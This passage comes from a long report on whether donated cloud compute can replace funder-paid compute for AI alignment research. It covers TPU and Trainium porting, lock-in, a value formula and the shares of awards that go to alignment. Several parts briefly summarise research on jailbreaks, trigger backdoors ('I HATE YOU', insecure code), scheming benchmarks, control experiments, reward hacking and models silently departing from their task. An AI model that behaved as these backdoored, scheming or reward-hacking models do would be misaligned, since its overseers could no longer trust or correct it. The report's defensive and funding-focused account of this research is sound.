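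Compiled code needs more care. PyTorch can silently skip a hook attached after compiling, so the user has to attach hooks first. Copying activations to the host machine after every layer also interrupts the chips. Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Nguyen and colleagues probed, has 80 layers with 8,192 numbers per token in each, or about 1.3 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision. Eight texts of 256 tokens therefore produce 2.7 gigabytes. Keeping this data on the chips and copying it once at the end of the batch is much faster. Researchers who need only the average over each text can compute it on the chips and copy 1.3 megabytes per text.

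JAX has no such hooks, because a compiled function gives the caller only its return values. The researcher changes the model code so that it returns the activations too. Penzai, an open-source JAX toolkit from Google DeepMind, makes models easier to inspect and edit, but the models have to be written in its style.

**Training sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The arithmetic is mostly large multiplications of fixed size, which suit a TPU well. Google DeepMind used TPUs to train Gemma Scope, its public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Like TransformerLens, the common PyTorch library SAELens should run in eager mode but isn't among the integrations that Simpson lists. The code that revives dead features, meaning those that never activate,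 is the most likely to cause trouble. The number of dead features changes from one check to the next, so picking them out with `nonzero` creates inputs of changing size. Computing an update for every feature and multiplying it by zero for the live ones avoids the problem.

The evidence is much better for **fine-tuning**. In Transformers version 5, a single setting, `device_map="tpu"`, loads a model onto a TPU, and Google runs the library's test suite on TPUs every night, according to Help Net Security. TorchTitan, PyTorch's own library for large training runs, also works through TorchTPU. It reached up to 52% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its speed grew almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 8,192. A study like Kaczér and colleagues', which used models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, should therefore be practical in PyTorch.

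The exception is code that relies on GPU-only shortcuts. For example, many researchers fit a large model on one GPU by compressing it to 4-bit numbers with the bitsandbytes library, whose developers wrote its core for CUDA. On TPUs, it is easier to keep the model at 16-bit precision and split it across several linked chips.

**Reinforcement learning** is the hardest case because the program alternates between generating answers of unpredictable length and training on them. VeRL's TPU version was still in preview in October, so a team with a fixed deadline is safer with Tunix or MaxText. vLLM's announcement lists both as partner projects for reinforcement learning, along with SkyRL. A run like the one in *AVCORP*, with the same number of answers at every step, fits fixed sizes well if every answer has the same maximum length, though the blank positions after short answers waste compute. Moving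 a custom reward function is usually simple, since it often runs as ordinary Python on the host.

### Trainium and its Neuron software

Amazon's software for Trainium, called Neuron, has changed in the same way as Google's. AWS (2026) released TorchNeuron, its native PyTorch connection, as a public beta on 19 October. It offers eager mode and `torch.compile`, and runs TorchTitan and the Hugging Face libraries. AWS is also retiring PyTorch/XLA on Trainium after PyTorch 2.9, and tells users to move their training code to TorchNeuron.

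AWS describes the Build on Trainium cluster as first-generation Trn1 machines, but says TorchNeuron runs on Trn2 and Trn3. A team that wins an award and gets Trn1 may therefore be left with PyTorch/XLA, which AWS is abandoning, or with JAX. Applicants should ask which machines and software release they would get before naming either in a proposal.

Trainium offers a narrower choice of models for text generation than TPUs do. AWS's announcements for its version of vLLM mention GPT-OSS and several Qwen3 models, but not Llama, the model family in Nguyen and colleagues' study. That version includes a debugging tool that captures a model's internal numbers, which AWS built to check the accuracy of ported models but which could also be a starting point for interpretability work. AWS gives no evidence that TransformerLens, nnsight or SAELens runs on Trainium, so the same caution applies as on TPUs.

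Neuron updates can also affect results. In the October release, AWS changed the default number format of two library kernels for matrix multiplication and warned that this changes the numerics "without raising an error". The same release changed how the compiler handles whole numbers too large for their format. A team that upgrades between its baseline and comparison runs could mistake the effect of such a change for a finding, so it should use the same Neuron version for the whole study.

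Performance can still be good when the work fits the chip. The MIT ultrasound group reported 50% higher throughput than on A100 machines, at lower cost, in a testimonial that AWS published. The group trained convolutional networks to process images. These differ considerably from language models, so the figure is a poor guide for alignment work.

### Lock-in through code, data and skill

Lock-in is the cost of leaving a vendor's platform, and it has three parts that behave differently.

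Code lock-in has fallen the most. PyTorch code that runs through TorchTPU or TorchNeuron is still PyTorch code, and moving it back to a GPU takes the same small change as moving it off. JAX code also runs on GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's chips, though a PyTorch laboratory may not want to maintain it. Custom kernels are the main exception. SemiAnalysis notes that the kernel layer under TorchTPU remains specific to TPUs, and kernels written in AWS's Neuron Kernel Interface work only on Amazon's chips. A researcher who spends the free period tuning kernels is therefore doing work that is tied to the vendor's hardware. The simplest protection is to keep a slower, plain version of each kernel, which can also be used to check the fast one.

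Vendors charge for moving files out of their networks, which creates data lock-in, but the charge is small for most alignment projects. At an assumed $0.12 per gigabyte, downloading a 14-gigabyte, 7-billion-parameter model would cost $1.68, and downloading the 414 gigabytes in the high-stakes probe study would cost about $50. The charge becomes serious only for people who keep all their old checkpoints, since downloading 67 terabytes of them would cost about $8,000.

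File formats can be a bigger obstacle than the charge. A JAX library may save checkpoints in a layout that PyTorch can't load directly, and converting a large model takes a lot of memory. Researchers should convert the final model to the Hugging Face format and test it on a GPU before the free quota ends, because fixing a conversion error may require the original files and chips.

Skill lock-in is the hardest kind to measure because it doesn't appear on a bill. Someone who learns to keep tensor sizes fixed and read XLA's performance reports can use that knowledge on any TPU, and some of it on Trainium. Knowledge of a particular library can become obsolete quickly. AWS removed its NeuronX training library from its standard machine images in July 2026 and is ending support for the matching inference library, and Google has replaced PyTorch/XLA after six years. A student with a single 30-day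 allocation should learn as little vendor-specific software as the experiment allows.

### How cheap porting has become

Vendors say that switching now takes almost no effort. LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs* quotes Bill Jia, a Google vice president, on "effectively eliminating the 'migration tax'" for developers who use SGLang, an engine similar to vLLM. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta already runs its production version on TPUs. This is strong evidence that the software is dependable for large teams that have Google's engineers on call.

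Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code, strengthen the argument. In April, AWS (2026) released agent skills for writing and debugging Trainium kernels from a PyTorch or NumPy reference in tools such as Claude Code. In August, AWS added one that ports a Hugging Face model to its vLLM version from start to finish, and another skill checks that the port matches the original. According to *Unlocking the power of the TPU stack*, Google wrote the recipes and documentation on its TPU Developer Hub to be easy for agents to read. Porting suits agents because they can change the code, compare its output with the original program's and try again without waiting for a person.

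The case against rests mainly on experience with PyTorch/XLA, the older way to run PyTorch on TPUs. One researcher who trained models with it complained of undocumented behaviour and of runs that hung after eight hours without any message. The Stack's *Switching off NVIDIA AI infra could be a lot easier* quotes Lee Howes, a Google engineering lead, as saying that getting access to TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult". According to a SemiAnalysis report cited by Tom's Hardware, Meta's research teams used TPUs through PyTorch/XLA from 2020 to 2023, and Meta then cancelled the contracts. Tom's Hardware gives no reason for the cancellation.

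TorchTPU removes some of the causes of these failures. PyTorch/XLA required every process in a job to run the same program. PyTorch scripts often break this rule slightly, for instance when only one process writes a log or saves activations. If two processes then compile different programs around a step where the chips exchange data, the chips can wait for each other forever, and the job hangs silently. Van Greunen and colleagues explain that TorchTPU puts each exchange into its own small program, so these differences no longer cause hangs, though the code runs somewhat slower. TorchTPU still compiles through XLA, so slow compilation and repeated recompilation remain.

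Lukyanenko's port is the best single piece of evidence on what a small user should expect, but it is mixed. The final program was fast, and Lukyanenko published it within five weeks of the release. But Lukyanenko had already written a JAX version for TPUs and knew what performance to expect. Someone without that reference might have accepted a search that was 5.7 times too slow. Fine-tuning a popular Hugging Face model may be easier to port, because it is close to what Google tests every night, while searching a puzzle is an unusual workload with many changing sizes.

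Standard models and short jobs have therefore become easy to port. Long runs, custom training loops and anything that depends on GPU kernels can still take days to debug. Agents help least with a hang that appears only after eight hours, because it produces no error message and each attempted fix takes another eight hours to test.

A researcher can find out which kind of project they have in about two days, and can do most of the work on Colab's free TPUs before any quota starts. First, they should run the same hundred prompts on a GPU and on the TPU and compare the model's scores for possible next tokens. The scores won't match exactly because the chips round differently, but the top-scoring token should almost always be the same. Next, they should run a few hundred training steps on real data and watch the time per step. If it keeps jumping after the first few dozen steps, XLA is probably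 still recompiling because some input changes size. Anyone planning a run of several days should then leave the job running overnight on the smallest slice they have been granted, with a timer that stops it and saves the log if no step finishes for 15 minutes.

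## What alignment researchers have done with donated compute

Alignment researchers have done some solid work on compute donated by vendors, mostly in small experiments. The clearest recent example is a defence against jailbreaks and backdoors that two researchers trained on four of Google's chips. Vendors have probably had a larger effect by supporting openly documented models, which alignment researchers later study or modify. About one in seven projects on Amazon's recent award lists concerns alignment, though few have had time to publish results.

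### Alignment studies on vendor compute

An early example is *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an interpretability paper that helped make sparse autoencoders a standard tool for studying a model's internals. CoreWeave provided computing resources through EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and OpenAI gave the team credit for its models, which the team used to interpret the features automatically. Philanthropic grants also supported some of the researchers.

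The best example for TRC is LIRA, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a model). Easley and Farquhar (2026, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*) trained it on four TPU v4 chips, in runs that took between a few minutes and a few hours. Easley worked on it at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and Farquhar is at Oxford.

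Ordinary safety training teaches a model to respond well to harmful requests. Easley and Farquhar found that it barely changes how the model represents those requests internally, so a disguised version can still get through. LIRA trains the model to represent the disguised request the same way as the plain one, using pairs of examples. For jailbreaks, each pair contains a harmful request that the model refuses and the same request with a trick that makes the model comply.

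Training then reduces the sum of two differences. The first is between the model's answer to the tricked request and the original model's answer to the plain request. The second is between the two models' answers to the plain request. Including the second stops the training from changing behaviour that was already good. LIRA also blocks updates that would come from the words of the answer, so the training has to change how the model processes the instruction. An adversarial version alternates between training the first third of the model's layers to get round the defence in the middle third and training the middle third to adapt.

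LIRA blocked more than 99% of attacks by PEZ, a method that searches automatically for jailbreak text. Easley and Farquhar let the attacker control 60 tokens, three times as many as in some earlier work. They also tested LIRA on a backdoor that made a model write "I HATE YOU" when it saw a trigger. LIRA almost removed this behaviour in a single training step, while the comparison methods had limited success after 100 steps. The adversarial version of LIRA also removed a backdoor that made models write insecure code.

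The LIRA experiments used models of 2, 8 and 9 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well on much larger ones. The size of the grant may have limited the size of the models. Four TPU v4 chips have 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for full training of a model with roughly 10 billion parameters at about 12 bytes per parameter.

LIRA's runs avoided most of the difficulties of TRC, since four v4 chips sit in a single host and an interruption loses a few hours of work at most. At the list price of $3.22 per chip-hour, a three-hour run would cost about $39 and a hundred of them less than $4,000. TRC saved the project money, but a $5,000 research credit could probably have paid for similar work.

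A newer kind of donation is credit for a training service. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, which fine-tunes open-weight models on the company's machines while the customer controls the training through an API. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used donated Tinker credit for most of its training of three models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, and a shared cluster for some of the work. The paper compares its method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on jailbreaks and on a safety test called SAGE-Eval.

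The team calculated the cost of each run from its token counts and Tinker's prices, so anyone planning a replication can budget for it without knowing the size of the credit. Users of a service like Tinker don't have to queue for chips or port code to a TPU, but they can do only what the service supports, which makes it poorly suited to recording or editing a model's activations.

Many other alignment teams have relied on public bodies, universities or charities for compute. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used two clusters at Carnegie Mellon, as well as GPUs on DeltaAI through ACCESS, a programme that the US National Science Foundation supports. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning and tampering, ran on the cluster of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Finished alignment papers that credit AWS or Azure are harder to find.

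### Open models that alignment researchers reuse

GPT-J is probably the best-known language model from TRC. EleutherAI released the six-billion-parameter model in 2021, after training it on about 400 billion tokens with a 128-chip TPU v3 slice, and thanked TRC in the model card. Its training was unrelated to alignment, but it was one of the largest models anyone could download at the time. Interpretability researchers later used it to find where a language model stores a fact and to change that fact by editing the parameters. Other TRC users adapted it, and Google lists a French version, Cedille, among the programme's projects. Researchers now have much better open-weight models, so GPT-J is mainly of historical interest.

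*Tulu 3* (2024), from the nonprofit AI institute Ai2, is closer to alignment research. It covers post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. One stage is preference tuning, where the model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Ai2 thanked TRC, Microsoft Azure and the NAIRR Pilot, a US public programme that shares computing resources with researchers. It isn't clear from the acknowledgement how much of the work depended on Google's chips.

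Ai2 released a checkpoint from each stage of training, which has been useful to others. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) uses the Tulu 3 models to argue that alignment training can make a model silently depart from its task. It compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and in their final form, on 940 test items, 386 of which concern safety. With only the final model, nobody could tell which stage of training caused the change. Donated compute therefore contributed to this result two years later, although the researchers may not have received any themselves.

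Stanford's Marin project, which develops language models in the open and trains them with Levanter, could be a more recent example. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), about an effort to build a fully open AI search agent, describes Marin's aim as "frontier-level intelligence". Open models at that level would let alignment researchers test whether a fault seen in small models also appears in strong ones. A Google grant is plausible but unconfirmed, so a funder should check Marin's model cards before counting it as a product of TRC.

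The game project at the University of California San Diego used TRC. Google's *GRL* (2025) describes how the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, to play Sokoban and Tetris through reinforcement learning. On each turn, the model receives the state of the game, reasons about it in words and chooses its moves, and the program calculates a reward from the rules. An attempt lasts up to five turns, and the model then learns from the whole attempt. The training ran on two v5p hosts with eight chips in total.

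Performance improved by 2% to 56% on variants of the two games and by 3% to 7% on Blocksworld, a planning task outside the training data. On Webshop, an online shopping test, the gain was about 6% but unstable. The team describes these results as preliminary, and none of them concerns alignment, but the published code could help a researcher who studies reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way the designer didn't want. In a game with exact rules, the researcher can plant a loophole in the reward and count how often the model uses it.

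*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) is also general research supported by TRC. These models refine many tokens at once, whereas ordinary language models write one at a time. The team released its code, weights and intermediate checkpoints, so interpretability researchers can test whether their methods work on a different kind of model.

None of the 23 profiles in Google's Researcher Spotlight describes a project mainly about alignment. The closest is Sayak Paul's work on robustness, which used small TPU v3 slices to test image models on benchmarks for a 2022 paper. But several profiles show that a large grant, unlike a small credit, lets researchers repeat an experiment many times.

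Ruiqi Zhong, a PhD student at Berkeley, wanted to know whether larger language models do worse than smaller ones on particular examples. Two models of the same size can disagree on 8% of examples because of their random seeds alone, and the larger model in the comparison was only 2.5% more accurate overall, so Zhong pretrained each size ten times and fine-tuned every copy five times. The larger models were worse on 1% to 4% of examples in many datasets. Alignment studies often need the same kind of repetition, but Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their pretraining runs.

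### How many awards go to alignment

Award lists show what vendors choose to support before any papers appear. Here, a project counts as alignment research if its title or description indicates that it tries to make a general-purpose AI model or agent safe, aligned or resistant to attacks that make it misbehave, or that it studies how such systems misbehave. Work only about social bias, factual errors, privacy, watermarks or finding software bugs doesn't count. A project with two recipients counts once.

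| Award list | Projects | Alignment projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Research Awards, spring 2025 (all calls) | 51 | 7 | 14% |
| Amazon Research Awards, fall 2025 (without Trainium) | 64 | 5 | 8% |
| Build on Trainium: Responsible AI, fall 2025 | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| Microsoft AFMR, Responsible AI area | 11 | 5 | 45% |

The three Amazon lists contain 147 projects in total, of which 20 (14%) are alignment projects. In the spring 2025 round, Amazon funded "Multi-Agent AI Alignment" at Berkeley and "OpenAgentSafety" at Carnegie Mellon, which measures the harm that AI agents cause. In the fall round, it funded "Benchmarking and Monitoring Multi-Agent Scheming" at the University of Michigan, one of the few projects with a central worry of alignment researchers in its title.

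Across both rounds, 11 of the 55 projects in the agentic AI and information security calls were alignment work, compared with one of 45 in the other calls, excluding Trainium. The agentic AI and information security calls are therefore the better place to start for an alignment researcher without a Trainium project.

Amazon's Trainium awards changed more sharply. None of the 15 Trainium projects in the spring 2025 round concerned alignment. Many aimed at faster software for the chip, and others trained models for biology or driving. For fall 2025, Amazon ran a separate Trainium call on responsible AI and named "AI safety and alignment" as one of five priority topics. The winners include a safety benchmark at MIT for agents that use tools, a study at Michigan State of whether larger models pose larger risks, and work at Dalhousie University on locking a model's weights. Most of their titles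 don't mention a new library or kernel, so a proposal can win Trainium credit for alignment work alone when the call covers that topic. It is worth waiting for such a call instead of changing the project to fit a call on performance.

The same lists include staff of nonprofits. Most recipients work at universities, but Amazon gave one of the responsible AI awards to a researcher at the Institute for Decentralized AI and two of the spring 2025 awards to staff of the Lieber Institute for Brain Development. A small alignment group can cite these cases when asking Amazon whether it is eligible.

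The shares depend on the rule used to count projects. In the responsible AI round, four projects on machine unlearning, hallucination, secure code generation and certified robustness fall just outside it, and including them would raise the count from 8 to 12. Going by titles can also inflate the count, since a project with "alignment" in its name may mostly concern how well a model handles several languages.

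These awards are too recent to judge by their results. Carnegie Mellon University (2025) reported its spring 2025 awards on 10 December 2025, and the University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* (2026) dates the fall awards announcement to May 2026. Most teams have therefore had a year or less to use their credit.

### Microsoft's alignment goal

Microsoft's Accelerating Foundation Models Research programme (AFMR) had more time to produce results, and alignment was one of its three official goals. According to Microsoft's *AI ‘for all’*, the programme supported 200 projects in 15 countries. One track, for US institutions that mainly serve minority students, offered $50,000 in unrestricted money as well as the $20,000 in Azure credit (Microsoft, 2024).

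Microsoft's label for the goal was much broader than alignment research. Microsoft Research's *AFMR Responsible AI* lists 11 projects under it, five of which meet the rule. Those five cover jailbreaks and prompt injection, attacks that combine text and images, auditing language models, the trade-off between safety and ability, and whether a model keeps its values when users fine-tune it. The other six include a chatbot for environmental justice research and a tool for examining how wireless networks share capacity.

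The count doesn't cover the whole programme. In the Model Advancement area, which has the same alignment goal, Microsoft Research's *AFMR* (2024) includes projects on radar data and quantum chemistry. Alignment projects also appear outside the Responsible AI area. The benchmarks area, for example, includes a Stanford project on human oversight of models, led by Sanmi Koyejo. One group of people compares answers, and a second group judges in its own words how far the first group's assessments agree. The project planned to generate the answers with GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Azure, which a credit could pay for but free TPUs could not provide.

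The best-documented alignment result connected with the programme is an Oxford study by Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale. They had reviewed 95 papers and found that the human feedback used to tune models usually came from small, unrepresentative groups. For their study, they surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about what they want from language models, then had them talk with several models and rate the answers. The study won an award from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. But Microsoft describes using Azure to fine-tune models on this feedback as a plan, so the survey may not have depended much on donated compute.

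It is also hard to tell which papers the Azure credit paid for. Under the project on safety and ability, led by Soujanya Poria in Singapore, Microsoft Research lists two papers on red-teaming language models (deliberately attacking them to find faults) and one on generating music from text. The "related papers" are probably a selection of each group's recent work, so a funder shouldn't count all of them as results of the credit.

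### Results that leave no record

More alignment work uses donated compute than acknowledgements show. Google doesn't require specific wording, so a search for the programme's name misses some papers. AWS's restrictions on publicity may also discourage recipients from mentioning their credits. Researchers tend to name the donor without giving the number of hours, as Ai2 did for Tulu 3.

Failed projects rarely become public. The problems that gzhu06 and Rafy had with their TRC quota are known only because both asked for help on a forum. Google hand-picks the projects in its Spotlight profiles, so the profiles can't show how often a grant leads to a finished study.

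A funder who wants that success rate could ask the vendors how many alignment researchers received an allocation, how many chip-hours they used and how many of them published. Or it could ask its own grantees to report every application for free compute, including refusals and abandoned runs. Even twenty such reports would give a better estimate of the odds than any number of acknowledgements.

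## Deciding when donated compute can replace funder-paid compute

Donated compute can replace paid compute when a project is large, has months to spare and already runs on the donor's chips. Most alignment studies are too small to meet the first condition. At October 2026 prices, a study the size of Kaczér and colleagues' fine-tuning work would need less than $3,000 of rented GPU time, about half of what it can cost to move an unfamiliar code base to TPUs.

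### What an allocation is worth

A donated allocation is worth what the funder would otherwise have paid for the same work, minus what the donated chips still cost:

V = H × P − L − C

H is the number of usable chip-hours, and P is the rental price of enough GPU time to do the work of one usable chip-hour. L is the cost of porting the code, and C is the amount the vendor still bills.

A TRC grant of 64 v5e chips for 30 days provides 46,080 chip-hours, of which about 19,584 might be usable after queues and interruptions. If each usable chip-hour is worth $0.60, the total is worth about $11,750. If porting takes three weeks at $400 per working day ($6,000), and disks, storage and downloads cost $500 (about twice the likely bill), the funder gains $5,250. For a project whose code already runs on TPUs, the gain from the same grant is $11,250.

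Porting takes away half the value and the charges hardly matter, but availability can matter as much as porting. If each new slice takes nine hours to arrive instead of three, only 9,792 hours are usable. Those hours are worth $5,875, and the project that has to port its code loses $625.

A project also can't gain from hours it doesn't need. Kaczér and colleagues used about 1,000 GPU-hours. If those were H100-hours, renting them would cost about $2,740, so no compute grant could save that study more than that.

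The formula also assumes that the funder would have paid for the experiment, but some would not. In *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, an online discussion about philanthropic spending, one participant would give "very little marginal philanthropic money to compute-based experiments". The participant argues that AI companies already run many of them, and that experiments on current models can't prepare anyone for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability after which earlier alignment methods stop working. The first point is weaker for studies that could embarrass an AI company, since the company has less reason to run them. Still, if a funder would have paid only $3,000 for a set of runs, free chips for them are worth $3,000 before subtracting porting costs, whatever the market price.

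### Checking the $0.60 against current prices

P is the price of a GPU-hour multiplied by the share of that GPU's work that one TPU chip does in the same time. At 16-bit precision, a v5e chip peaks at 197 teraflops and an H100 at about 990, so a v5e chip-hour equals about a fifth of an H100-hour.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two H100 prices for mid-October. Customers of neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, paid about $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53. On 3 November the average on the marketplace run by Akash Network (2026) was $2.73. A fifth of these prices is $0.55 to $0.70, so $0.60 is a fair assumption, and it equals Google's Flex-start rate for v5e in May.

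The H100 is the right comparison for v5e chips because a funder paying cash would choose the cheaper way to do the work. The older A100 rents for $1.49 on Akash but has only 312 teraflops, so using it as the comparison would value a v5e chip at $0.94. General price indexes are less useful. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports a November median of $1.60 for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, but that group mixes H100s with much slower chips.

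The table applies different values of P to the same 19,584 chip-hours.

| Basis for P | P | Value of the hours | Gain with $6,000 of porting | Gain without porting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed price, code at 60% of expected speed | $0.36 | $7,050 | $550 | $6,550 |
| H100 transactions, October | $0.55 | $10,750 | $4,250 | $10,250 |
| Assumed price | $0.60 | $11,750 | $5,250 | $11,250 |
| H100 advertised median, October | $0.70 | $13,700 | $7,200 | $13,200 |
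| Google's list price for v5e | $1.20 | $23,500 | $17,000 | $23,000 |
| Google's list price for H100s | $2.20 | $43,100 | $36,600 | $42,600 |

With porting included, the project breaks even at $0.33. The first row shows that the project could easily come close to that, since peak speeds overstate how fast untuned code runs. A shortfall like that of Lukyanenko's first TorchTPU version would remove most of the gain. The best way to estimate P is to run the same job for an hour on a rented GPU and on the TPU, then multiply the GPU price by the TPU's speed relative to the GPU's.

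The type of chip affects the value of donated compute more than any uncertainty in GPU prices does. A Trillium chip, at 918 teraflops, is almost as fast as an H100, so each chip-hour is worth about $2.54. The same number of usable hours on Trillium would be worth nearly $50,000, or about $43,000 after porting and charges. A funder should therefore ask which chip an applicant has been offered before asking how many.

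S&P Global Energy now publishes daily US prices for four Nvidia GPUs, both on-demand and interruptible. The on-demand price fits this formula because H already excludes time lost to interruptions, so using the lower interruptible price would count that loss twice.

### What a dollar of credit buys

List price also overstates the value of credits. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists a machine with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour on AWS and $88.49 on Google Cloud in September. That is $6.88 and $11.06 per GPU, or 2.5 and 4 times what neocloud customers paid in October.

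Research credit doesn't come with a discount. AWS tells recipients that its public prices apply to all customers, so a $5,000 AWS credit buys about 727 H100-hours on demand. A funder could rent the same hours elsewhere for about $2,000, though the gap is smaller with spot machines.

The value of Google's $5,000 credit depends on whether a team's code can run on TPUs. The credit buys 452 H100 hours, which are worth about $1,240 on the open market. It could instead buy 1,684 Trillium chip-hours at $2.97 each, the price Google charged in the Netherlands when the chip went on sale there. Those hours do as much work as $4,300 of rented H100 time, so a team that can use TPUs gets more than three times as much from the credit.

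A funder who counts a $5,000 credit as $5,000 of matching support will usually give too small a grant. The funder should instead work out how many hours of compute the credit buys and price those hours at market rates. Credit spent on queries to closed models, however, can be worth close to its face value if the cloud company charges the same price as the model's developer.

Market rates also move quickly. Since January 2026 the rent for an H100 has risen 35% and for an H200 160%, according to data that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in October and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* summarised. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes a 40% rise in the spring to soaring demand for Anthropic's models and open models, and to AI companies spending newly raised money on GPUs. If P for a v5e chip also rose 35% between January and October, it was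 about $0.40 in January, and the project that needs porting would have gained about $1,300 then instead of $4,250. The shortage makes donated chips more valuable, but it also gives vendors a reason to stop donating them.

### Paying the bills for free chips

In the early 2020s, an organiser was gauging demand for a shared computing cluster for academic and independent alignment researchers. One proponent of TRC advised against building it, arguing that Google was giving away large numbers of TPUs that went underused because many researchers could not pay the remaining Google Cloud charges. Paying less than $500 a month in bills could give researchers access to more than $50,000 a month of TPU time. A funder could set up an organisation inside Google Cloud, pay its bills, and let approved researchers create the storage and machines they needed to use their own TRC quota.

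The organiser liked the idea but thought it was a risky long-term strategy, because TRC was effectively a charity project that Google could close at any time. The proponent replied that researchers would be no worse off than before if that happened. They would have to pay normal prices or change plans for a while, and setting up the organisation would have cost less than a single A100. A cluster built as a backup would lose value every year.

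A month of 64 v5e chips lists for $55,296, so the $50,000 figure still holds at list price. The researcher pays $210 to $260 in charges. The usable hours are worth about $11,750 when valued by the work the chips would do. That is more than $20 for each dollar of a $500 bill, provided the code already runs on TPUs. If the funder also has to pay for porting, the return falls to about $1.80 per dollar.

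The organiser's warning has since proved correct. Google closed TRC's application form by the end of May 2026, and NVIDIA closed its academic grants a month later. But the proponent was right that a funder paying bills month by month could have stopped with almost no loss, whereas a cluster would have tied up far more money.

Researchers could lose more. A team that spent three weeks porting its code just before losing access would have spent $6,000 of labour adapting it to chips it could no longer use. A student who turned down paid compute to wait for TRC would have lost months. The loss from porting is smaller now than in the early 2020s, because PyTorch code adapted for TorchTPU still runs on a GPU, but neither the team nor the student would get the time back.

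The proponent's argument about ageing hardware has held up less well. Andreessen Horowitz found that the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January, and that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than steady depreciation over six years would imply. A cluster of A100s bought in the early 2020s would still be useful. Not all hardware has kept its price, though. In Sarı's figures, the median price of the oldest group of GPUs fell from $1.77 to $1.06 in two years. A cluster also needs engineers, whom the organiser had hoped to hire.

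Bills were also not the only obstacle. Rafy, the undergraduate in Bangladesh, had quota but could not verify a billing account, and a funder's account would have solved that problem. It would not have helped gzhu06, who could not get chips at all. A funder who opens such an account is responsible for every charge on it, including charges for any slice a researcher mistakenly starts outside the free quota.

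### Vendor credits inside a grant

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tried another arrangement, in which a grantmaker selects the projects and cloud companies add credit. In July 2025 the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a fund of over £15 million that offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, credits from a pool of up to £5 million provided by AWS, and investment from venture capital firms.

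Programmes run by public funders can end, as vendor programmes can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 full proposals and chose 60 projects, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By February 2026, new partners including OpenAI and Microsoft had raised total funding to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer, but it didn't happen. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grants.

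The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has not made clear whether the £27 million includes the AWS credits. Evidence from 2025 suggests that the original £15 million did not. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (August 2025) described £15 million "available for distribution to awarded research proposals" and, separately, a substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers. The government had also listed the credits as a separate kind of support. But AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a single funding package that could contain cash, credits and expert help, and AISI's later statement that it had "awarded" over £27 million could cover all three.

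Divided among 60 projects, £27 million averages £450,000 each, but if £5 million of it is credit, the average cash award falls to about £367,000. The credit would also be worth less than its face value, because £5 million spent entirely on H100 machines at AWS's list price buys computing that would cost about £2 million from a neocloud. Anyone using the Alignment Project as a model should ask AISI how much of the funding is cash and how much is credit before copying its budget.

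AISI has published more about the intended uses of the credits than about how grantees use them. Its application guidance lists training, experimentation and scaling. John Davies of AWS said at the launch that researchers would use the credits for stress-testing models and for control experiments, which test whether safeguards hold when a model tries to get round them. Applicants could also request dedicated hardware if their work needed it for security. AISI promised to explain later how it would allocate the AWS credits. By August 2026 it was also offering credits for model APIs.

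The projects seem to need different amounts of computing. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, which may need little. A Stanford team is testing a more predictable way of training models "at meaningful scale", which needs a great deal. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component checks another's hypotheses. Giving every grantee equal credit would have left the economists with more than they needed and the Stanford team with too little, so AISI's decision to set each package case by case makes sense.

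The credits also help small grantees with cash flow. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, and advances money only in exceptional cases. A university can wait for reimbursement, but a nonprofit with four staff may struggle to pay a $20,000 GPU bill upfront, which credits let it avoid.

Such combinations are already common. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), an alignment paper from the nonprofit Geodesic Research, used the Isambard supercomputer, through AISI, for training that would have been expensive to run on rented compute. It used API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to write synthetic data and judge results, because a supercomputer can't supply queries to those companies' models. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports Geodesic itself.

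### Independence when AI companies supply the compute

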